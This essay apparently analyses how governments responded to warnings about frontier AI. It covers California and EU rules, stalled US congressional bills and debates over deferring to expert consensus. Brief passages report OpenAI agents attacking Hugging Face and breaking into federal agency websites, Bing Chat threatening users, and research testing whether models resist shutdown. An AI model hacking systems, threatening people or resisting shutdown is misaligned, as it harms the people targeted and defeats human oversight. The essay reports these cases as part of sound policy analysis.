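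Companies usually pay for their own audits, so an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the next contract. This can weaken an audit requirement. Two California bills that were before Newsom in September 2026 dealt with versions of this problem. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. The original SB 813 would have let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection against lawsuits, so they would have had a reason to seek a lenient certifier unless the state supervised certifiers closely.

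### How state AI policy became partisan

Before ChatGPT's release, state legislators from both parties were fairly open to regulating AI. In a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson and colleagues found that 65% thought it was better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no clear difference between the parties. The parties differed on how to regulate, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favoring formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight.

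Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Bipartisan support tended to weaken once a bill went beyond disclosure or touched on an issue that already divided the parties. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties backed a law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race.

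An Idaho bill on software that predicts how defendants will behave before trial originally required proof that the software was free from bias. The sponsor dropped that requirement and kept only one for transparency about how the software worked, and the bill passed unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business such software threatened, helped draft the bill. Politicians who distrust regulation may therefore accept rules that protect an established industry from AI.

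Expert witnesses may have helped keep some debates bipartisan. When Colorado debated AI in insurance pricing in 2021, insurers opposed the bill, civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing, and some Republicans voted for it. Legislators from both parties also ranked academics second among seven groups to consult on the ethics of AI.

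But the two Colorado bills differed in many other ways. The insurance bill regulated private companies with experienced lobbyists. The facial recognition bill covered public bodies, and only two witnesses opposed it. The academics may have made little difference. Only about 2% of the invited legislators answered the survey, and none were from California. The four laws also had nothing to do with frontier models.

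Jacobson and colleagues call some of the early agreement a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans could accept a disclosure law as the lightest available rule, while Democrats could see it as a first step towards stronger ones. The agreement behind SB 53 may be similar, and if so, it could break down when legislators propose compulsory audits or limits on which models companies may release.

### The European Union

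The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft regulated AI mainly by use, with strict duties for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well, because the same model can write poems and screen job applicants. National governments had already begun to discuss such models when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and its popularity made them much harder to leave out of the act. In April 2023, more than 50 researchers and organisations argued that the act should cover general-purpose AI throughout its development. In June, the European Parliament voted for specific duties on developers of general-purpose AI.

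France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models that November and proposed codes of conduct instead. France was home to Mistral and Germany to Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's most promising AI companies. As Olson and Wilson would predict, the governments with developers to protect objected most. American companies stood to bear much of the cost, but their employees and investors mostly could not vote in European elections.

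Negotiators settled on two levels of duties in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must provide technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing for safety, reducing risks, maintaining cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

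The Commission can also add models below that threshold, based on criteria such as their number of business users. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a scientific panel can issue formal alerts about risky models below the threshold. This gives independent experts a clearer way to warn regulators than an open letter, though the Commission still decides whether to act.

Experts had the most influence over the details. The act sets out what developers must achieve but not exactly how to achieve it, so the Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, to draft a code of practice. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment on the drafts. The code was published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, developers of systemic-risk models are expected to define in advance what level of risk they would not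 accept, and to use independent outside evaluators in most cases. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement for outside evaluation.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Campaign groups complained that developers had better access to the drafters than other participants. The experts worked within limits politicians had already set, and the code needed approval from the Commission and member states.

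The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

By then the EU had begun to delay other parts of the act. In 2025, dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not change when enforcement would start for general-purpose models.

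The high-risk rules affect many European banks, hospitals and manufacturers, while the strictest rules on general-purpose models affect a few mostly American companies. That could explain why the EU delayed the high-risk rules but not the model rules. Another reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed for the high-risk rules were late.

### Britain, and how far each measure got

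Britain has more government experts on frontier AI than any American state, but they have no frontier AI law to apply. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim that July. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

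British ministers have wanted to attract American investment and avoid a dispute with Washington, which may explain the delay in passing a law. Voluntary testing by Britain's AI Security Institute may also have made a law seem less urgent.

| Measure | Furthest step of uptake |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Proposed as a rule; passed by the legislature, then vetoed |
| SB 53 | Adopted, in force since January 2026 |
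| RAISE Act | Adopted, with its main duties due in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Adopted |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | At least proposed as rules |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Adopted, with powers to enforce since August 2026 |
| UK frontier AI bill | On the agenda |

The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The EU's rules are therefore much more likely to change what a large company does, if the Commission is willing to fine American companies when the US government objects.

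## What have the US Congress and president done with warnings about AI?

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, but the US federal government does not. By early December 2026, Congress had held forums and hearings and considered at least half a dozen bills on the most capable models, but had passed none. President Donald Trump had signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. Few members of Congress dismissed the warnings outright, and many of the obstacles to the bills had little to do with how dangerous AI is.

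### The record up to 2025

In 2023 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, formed a bipartisan working group on AI and invited technology executives and other experts to a series of forums. That October, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. But a president can cancel a predecessor's order without Congress, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

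Schumer's group recommended in a 2024 report spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it, but little followed, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

Congress's most decisive vote on AI left states free to regulate it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz proposed the moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), but even he voted to remove it. The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about catastrophic risk, because a senator could have opposed the moratorium just to protect a state's laws on deepfakes or children's safety.

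Trump then pursued a similar aim without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order telling the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose laws the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to some federal broadband money. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Alan Butler argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But the administration can still pressure states. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

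Utah's legislators faced the same pressure, although their state is firmly Republican. A bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as California's law does. It cleared a committee without dissent. The White House then sent a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). We can't be sure that the letter caused the bill to fail.

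### The Hugging Face attack and Amodei's essay

In June 2026 Trump signed an order suggesting, but not requiring, that companies give the government 30 days to look at new models before releasing them. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes notable resistance to the order inside the administration. By August, five Democratic senators had complained in a letter about opaque standards and unpredictable oversight, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office.

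After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, supporters of regulation had a real incident to cite. Within days, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a House bill that would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to the newsletter Settra (2026).

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. It would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But its lead authors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had already published a draft AI bill in June, so the attack did not prompt their work. This fits Kingdon's account, in which proposals are often ready before the event that draws attention to them.

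Party leaders said much more about AI in September. On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. Within hours, Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed with Amodei.

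Congress was in recess before 14 September, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*, so September was the first chance for most members to respond in Washington to either the attack or the insiders' warnings. The timing therefore does not show that the warnings prompted Congress to respond when the attack had not.

Members of Congress then cited the attack repeatedly. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal programme for testing AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a letter in which they wrote that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage rogue agents could do. On 16 September seven House Democrats and three Republicans, led by Don Beyer, urged leaders to "urgently advance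 legislation". The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that they called such incidents "warning shots". These appeals put AI firmly on the agenda, but only ten of the 435 House members signed Beyer's, far short of a majority.

### How the Senate bills stalled

The most promising talks were in the Senate, where the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a bill might appear as early as the following week. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the negotiators were debating a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

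By 29 September the talks had stopped. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not work on a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Two other senators tried to pass bills more quickly by unanimous consent, which requires no recorded vote unless a senator objects. On 16 September, the Republican John Kennedy sought consent for a bill that would require a "kill switch" in advanced AI models, but Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. On 29 September, Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Cruz objected. *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (Roll Call, 2026) reported the exchange, and *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Warner's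 office confirmed it.

A single objection is very weak evidence of what the whole Senate wants. If each of the 100 senators had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, a request would fail 63% of the time. Senators also make such requests partly to put their opponents on record.

| Proposal | What it would require | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune's talks | Proof that developers take reasonable care | Stalled in September |
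| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | A shutdown switch that the company controls | Paul blocked it |
| Warner's bill | An AI Safety Board with enforceable standards, and access to new models 45 days before release | Cruz blocked it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | A federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Sponsors asked leaders for a vote |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, audits and incident reports; the commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Trahan is revising it |
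| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligent AI, and a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced it in September |

Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety, but objected that Warner's bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges". Yet the talks he took part in had also considered giving the commerce secretary new powers to demand evidence from developers, though not to set standards for them. The two sides disagreed more about the remedy than about the hazard. AI researchers have not agreed on a remedy of this kind, so Cruz did not override an expert consensus.

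### The White House accord

On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump had lunch with leading figures in the AI industry. He and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord that promises internal controls and outside auditors. The accord makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely" and says it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

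The accord is voluntary. When asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." He also said that the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. But those agencies mostly investigate crimes after they happen, while the warnings are about harms that might be irreversible.

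Self-regulation had produced some results. The day before the lunch, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model that had failed its internal safety tests. But The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* reports that only days earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had got into the websites of three federal agencies. The cancellation shows that OpenAI can restrain itself at least once, but not that its competitors would do the same or that OpenAI would do so again just before selling shares to the public.

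### The reasons for waiting

Leaders who opposed quick legislation gave three main reasons. The one they repeated most was competition with China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". But Thune, from the same party, thought Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead.

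The strength of the China argument depends on the rule. The access requirement in Warner's bill would delay a release by at most 45 days, and by less if the developer already spends weeks testing a finished model. If every model came out 45 days late, the company would stay 45 days behind where it would have been, rather than falling further behind each year. If the United States is leading "by a lot", as Trump has said, it could accept that delay and stay ahead. However, the board's standards might cause longer delays, and the argument is much stronger against an open-ended pause like the one Sanders wants, unless China agrees to pause too.

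Johnson's second reason was that Congress is "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building AI. Those people do know more, especially about unreleased models, but legislators also know little about drugs or aircraft, and they usually respond by giving the decision to an agency. In July, Warner compared testing AI before release to the safety standards for drugs and cars (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). His board would have followed that model. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price.

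The industry is divided, so deferring to it would not settle the matter. Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted more oversight, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger. Trump found it suspicious that business leaders would ask for rules that could bankrupt them, and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". Rahm Emanuel, President Barack Obama's former chief of staff, had also never seen an industry ask for regulation, but he took the request as a reason to act. Both men overlooked companies like DuPont, which came to support limits on the CFCs it made.

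The third reason was the risk of a hasty law. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that when Paul objected to the bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study superintelligent AI first. Kennedy replied that another study could add delay.

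Paul's worry is reasonable if a bill defines "advanced AI" loosely, but a narrow definition would answer much of it. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company that makes ordinary prescription software would have no duties under it. More study would be useful if it could change what Congress does, and a unanimous panel can still lead a government into a serious mistake, as happened with the swine flu programme of 1976. But senators had been studying AI since 2023, and another general inquiry would probably have taught them little.

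Cruz also complained about haste, saying Congress should not legislate "in a closed manner". Warner's bill did not have a number yet, and passing it by unanimous consent would have skipped the committee stage. But Cruz chaired the committee most likely to handle the bill, so he was in a good position to arrange a more open debate.

### Obstacles unrelated to the risk

If every expert and senator agreed on exactly how dangerous AI is, Paul's and Johnson's arguments might change, but several other obstacles would remain.

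| Obstacle | How it got in the way | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The House had four working days left before the election when it returned in September | The speaker |
| Committee jurisdiction | AI touches security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so no single committee is in charge | Party leaders |
| Preemption | Many Republicans want a federal law to displace state laws, and most Democrats do not | Negotiators from both parties |
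| Electoral timing | Many Democrats preferred to wait until they might control Congress | The voters, in November |
| Presidential opposition | Trump can veto a bill | Trump, or two-thirds of both chambers |

Congress's schedule was partly a choice. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, but he let members go home for six weeks. Beyer thought that several bills had enough support to pass and called the delay "very much a leadership issue". Congress moved fast during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, but in those cases the harm had already begun and Congress was largely handing out money, which is much easier to agree on than new duties for a powerful industry.

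Preemption was harder to settle because each side wanted something from it. Trade groups argue that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimated that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.

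State legislators object that Congress wants to stop them from acting while it does nothing itself. In June, 203 of them from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws in Obernolte and Trahan's House draft, which Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia told a panel (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

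One possible compromise is to make the federal rule a floor instead of a ceiling. If Congress set a seven-day deadline for reporting serious incidents, for example, a floor would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour deadline, while a ceiling would prevent New York from enforcing its deadline. A floor would keep the strongest state protections, but companies would still have to follow different laws in different states, which they want preemption to end.

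Preemption can therefore block a safety bill even when both parties like its safety rules. When Cruz objected to Warner's bill, he said federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork of state laws". If a Republican won't accept safety rules without preemption and a Democrat won't accept preemption, stronger evidence of danger may not help much. It might even make both hold out for more, since each would know how badly the other wants a law.

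Trump's opposition comes only partly from doubts about the risk. He plainly thinks the warnings are exaggerated, so better evidence might persuade him. But he also sees AI as a source of growth and a contest with China, and he would still have those reasons if he accepted that the risk was real.

### After the midterms

The November election removed one obstacle by giving Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Beyer, Moran and the Democrat George Whitesides, has more than two dozen House members from both parties. Its members plan to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. But a caucus is an informal group and, unlike a committee, can't send a bill to the floor.

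Democrats have not settled which committee should handle AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, but the incoming heads of other committees were cautious about it, according to a report carried by WFTV. Cruz said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense". Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

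Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act for the new Congress, because bills that have not passed expire at the end of each Congress. Her 19 November outline changes the preemption clause so that federal rules set a minimum that states can exceed. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte, her Republican partner, had not agreed to the changes. The rewrite might please more Democrats but lose the Republican support that made the original bill unusual.

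By 4 December neither chamber had passed a frontier AI safety bill, and lawmakers still disagreed about preemption and about which ideas belonged in a final law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so they would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and, with every member voting, 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

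Congress could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants to sign. In December, members of both parties were already trying to use the annual defence bill to limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported the idea. Supporters of chip limits can present them as a way to win the race with China, but a safety rule for American companies is much harder to justify that way.

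## Should a near-unanimous expert view settle what a government does?

Near-unanimity among experts is a very good reason to accept a factual claim but a much weaker reason to adopt a particular rule, because choosing a rule means deciding how much risk is worth accepting. There was no expert consensus on which AI bill Congress should pass, but even a consensus should not have settled the matter by itself.

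### The case for deference

A senator who votes on air quality, missiles and drug prices in the same month doesn't have time to learn toxicology, and neither do most voters. Expert agreement makes it easier to decide, because a senator who can't follow the technical arguments can still find out how many specialists accept the conclusion.

Suppose experts are right 95% of the time when they nearly all agree on a technical yes-or-no question, and a senator who relies on personal judgment is right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the senator and the experts will disagree on about 41 of every 100 such questions. The experts will be right on 38 of those and the senator on three.

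Ignoring a correct warning can do more harm than following a false one, because a government can usually repeal an unnecessary rule but can't reverse deaths. This argument for acting on warnings is weaker when the precaution is itself dangerous, as the swine flu vaccine turned out to be for a few people in 1976.

Politicians also have bad reasons to ignore good advice, since voters seldom reward prevention. A legislature can limit its freedom to do so by committing in advance to follow experts, much as Congress gave up the power to pick which military bases to close.

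### One estimate, two rules

Suppose experts agree that a new kind of AI model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would kill a million people. They also agree that mandatory testing would halve that chance and cost $20 billion, and that a ban would cut it to 0.1% but cost $120 billion in lost products and research.

Two officials accept all these figures. One values preventing a death at $10 million, close to what US regulators commonly use. The other uses $30 million, because she thinks a million deaths at once would damage a society far more than a million deaths in separate accidents.

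| | No rule | Compulsory testing | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of the rule | $0 | $20 billion | $120 billion |
| Total cost at $10 million per death | $100 billion | $70 billion | $130 billion |
| Total cost at $30 million per death | $300 billion | $170 billion | $150 billion |

The first official chooses testing and the second chooses the ban, and neither has made a mistake. The ban is the better choice if preventing a death is valued at more than $25 million, and no experiment on an AI model could show whether it should be valued that highly.

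The experts' agreement still narrows the choice. Both officials prefer testing to no rule, and so would anyone who values preventing a death at more than $4 million. An official who accepted the figures but wanted no rule would have to defend a lower value in public. In reality, AI experts agree much less about the odds of a catastrophe, and hardly at all about how much a given rule would reduce them.

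### Questions that science can't answer

Science may be unable to determine some of these numbers at all. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions that sound factual but that science can't answer. One was whether a radiation dose roughly equal to what regulators then accepted per year would raise the mutation rate in mice by 0.5%. Testing this directly would have required about eight billion mice.

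Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers could combine the failure rates of individual parts to estimate a chance of about one in ten million per reactor per year, but they couldn't prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Checking the estimate would require running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to see, on average, one accident. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are even harder to check, because nobody can list the parts whose failure rates would go into the calculation.

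A letter in *Minerva*, the journal that published Weinberg's essay, proposed separating questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. AI raises both kinds. Researchers can test whether a model tries to avoid being switched off, and better tests may settle disputes about that. But they can't measure how often humanity would survive the century, because they can't repeat it.

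Weinberg wanted scientists to settle strictly scientific questions among themselves. On other questions, he thought their first duty was to say where the science ended. He complained that neither side in a bitter dispute over low-level radiation had been quite willing to do this. He thought the public had a right to take part as much as it wanted in questions that went beyond the science.

Weinberg also thought that public participation could improve safety. American reactors of the time had containment shells to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Soviet pressurised water reactors had until recently lacked them, because Soviet engineers insisted that an accident bad enough to need one was not credible. American engineers, unlike their Soviet counterparts, had to defend their designs in public. Weinberg acknowledged that an influential American committee of safety experts might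 also explain the difference, so the case is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to assume that outsiders can only hinder experts.

### Judgment inside the committee

Weinberg's advice assumes that experts can find the line between science and everything else. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and government, doubts that this line exists before anyone gives advice. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she says that the process of advising creates the boundary between science and policy.

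A committee assessing whether a chemical is safe must first decide which studies are relevant, how reliable a new result has to be, and which dissenters deserve a hearing. Jasanoff calls such choices value judgments in her essay for Doubleday and Wilsdon's collection *Future Directions for Scientific Advice in Whitehall* (2013). The committee may then present its answer as pure science, but a minister who accepts the answer also accepts those judgments.

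In *Judgment Under Siege* (2005), Jasanoff argues that governments ask whether the research is sound and whether the advisers are biased, but often fail to examine the advisory body itself. For example, an AI panel with honest members and excellent research could still mislead a minister because the official who wrote its instructions left out military uses. Governments that want the public to trust a panel therefore need to let outsiders question its instructions, membership and procedures.

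A politician could use the view that all advice contains value judgments to dismiss any inconvenient finding as political. Jasanoff does not want to discard expertise, and it is fair to ask a minister who rejects advice which judgment in it was wrong. Other people can check a claim that the committee ignored military uses, but not a general complaint that experts have their own agenda.

### Shared mistakes and missing mandates

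The senator in the earlier example did badly partly because I assumed that nearly unanimous experts are right 95% of the time. They may be much less reliable if they all learned the same thing from the same people, or if one industry pays for most of the research, as happened with leaded petrol. The political theorist Harold Laski, whom Weinberg quotes, complained in 1930 that experts tend to neglect evidence from outside their own ranks.

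AI researchers have particular reasons to share a bias, though it is hard to say in which direction. Many depend on AI companies for money or jobs, which might make them play down the danger. But people often enter the field because they believe AI will change the world, and that belief also makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

Voters also can't remove experts they disagree with. A legislature can partly solve this by making the value judgment itself and leaving the technical work to an agency, as Congress did with air pollution. The EPA still has to decide how large a safety margin is adequate, but voters can remove the legislators who wrote the standard.

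The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. suggests another way for experts to help without taking over the decision. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he distinguishes an issue advocate, who tries to narrow a politician's choice to one policy, from an honest broker, who widens or clarifies the range of options. In the boiler example, an advocate would tell the minister to ban the boiler, while a broker would set out the ban, the gas sensor and perhaps compulsory insurance, with the likely effects of each.

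Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to experts who push a policy while claiming only to report the science. He also acknowledges that facts can settle some decisions. If a tornado is heading for a building and everyone inside wants to live, a reliable forecast is all they need to decide to go to the basement. Facts could not settle an argument about abortion in the same way, because people want different things.

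AI policy has features of both. Nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, but they disagree about how much to give up for a small reduction in the risk. An honest broker would suit that kind of decision, but the broker still has to choose which options to list, and a minister who wants to do little can always pick the weakest one.

### How much evidence should AI rules need?

In 2024, 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who later co-wrote California's report on frontier AI, argued that "highly committal" AI policies should rest on strong evidence of risk. They wanted more research on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Bommasani and 19 co-authors developed the argument in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* in 2025. They said that evidence should inform policy and that policy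 should speed up the production of evidence.

Demanding evidence before regulating is reasonable, because a rule based on a mistaken theory could burden thousands of developers without making anyone safer. But Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that waiting for strong evidence can make that evidence harder to obtain. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

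The available evidence is also skewed towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. A former head of research at British American Tobacco later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

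Casper and colleagues' solution depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. A substantive rule limits what developers can do, such as which models they may release, while a process rule limits how they do it, for instance by making them register a model or report incidents. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these would produce the missing evidence.

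A duty to document risks matters because companies otherwise have a reason not to write them down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help the other side win a lawsuit. They list 15 process goals, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully met nine, while Britain and the United States had each met one, by setting up a government AI institute.

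Bommasani's side could answer that a lack of evidence would justify reporting requirements for any technology that somebody can imagine going wrong. Officials therefore still need some evidence that a hazard is plausible before they demand reports on it. A required report can also be long and useless. Tobacco companies asked for more research in bad faith, but careful scientists ask for it too, so the request alone doesn't show whether someone is stalling.

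Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article because five of its 17 authors did not disclose links to companies that AI rules might affect, including Meta. The article's website later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers should know about those links, but the links don't make the article's argument wrong.

### Can a government use a number nobody can check?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Bommasani on estimates of extinction risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a government should be able to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that nobody can do this with current estimates. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI forecasters have nothing comparable. In a months-long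 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and forecasting specialists gave a median of 0.38%.

A good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Someone could therefore exaggerate rare dangers for a whole career and still have an excellent record.

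Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagrees, arguing in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare or unique events can be useful for policy. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay questioned how, if the risk of extinction is so uncertain, the two can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase it.

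A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to allow a release. It can at least ask how much a rule would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. A rule that costs $2 billion and might prevent a $1 trillion disaster is worth having if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Officials may find it easier to judge whether a rule could plausibly do that than to choose between estimates of 0.25% and 12%. But they would still be guessing about the rule's effect, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the calculation shouldn't count for much by itself.

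The three sides are closer on rules that impose little burden than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and incident reporting could qualify because it would also reveal ordinary faults. The three sides disagree mainly about bans and pauses. Governments have time to collect evidence before deciding on these if a catastrophe is decades away, but if it is two years away, the incident reports may arrive too late to be useful.

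### A conference that organises consensus

Bommasani also wants someone to work out what AI researchers agree on. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, he proposes that the conference try a standing working group, a track for policy papers, and debates with surveys before and after. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024. His model is the IPCC, whose authors talk until they agree instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms to describe the uncertainty. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misstate the science.

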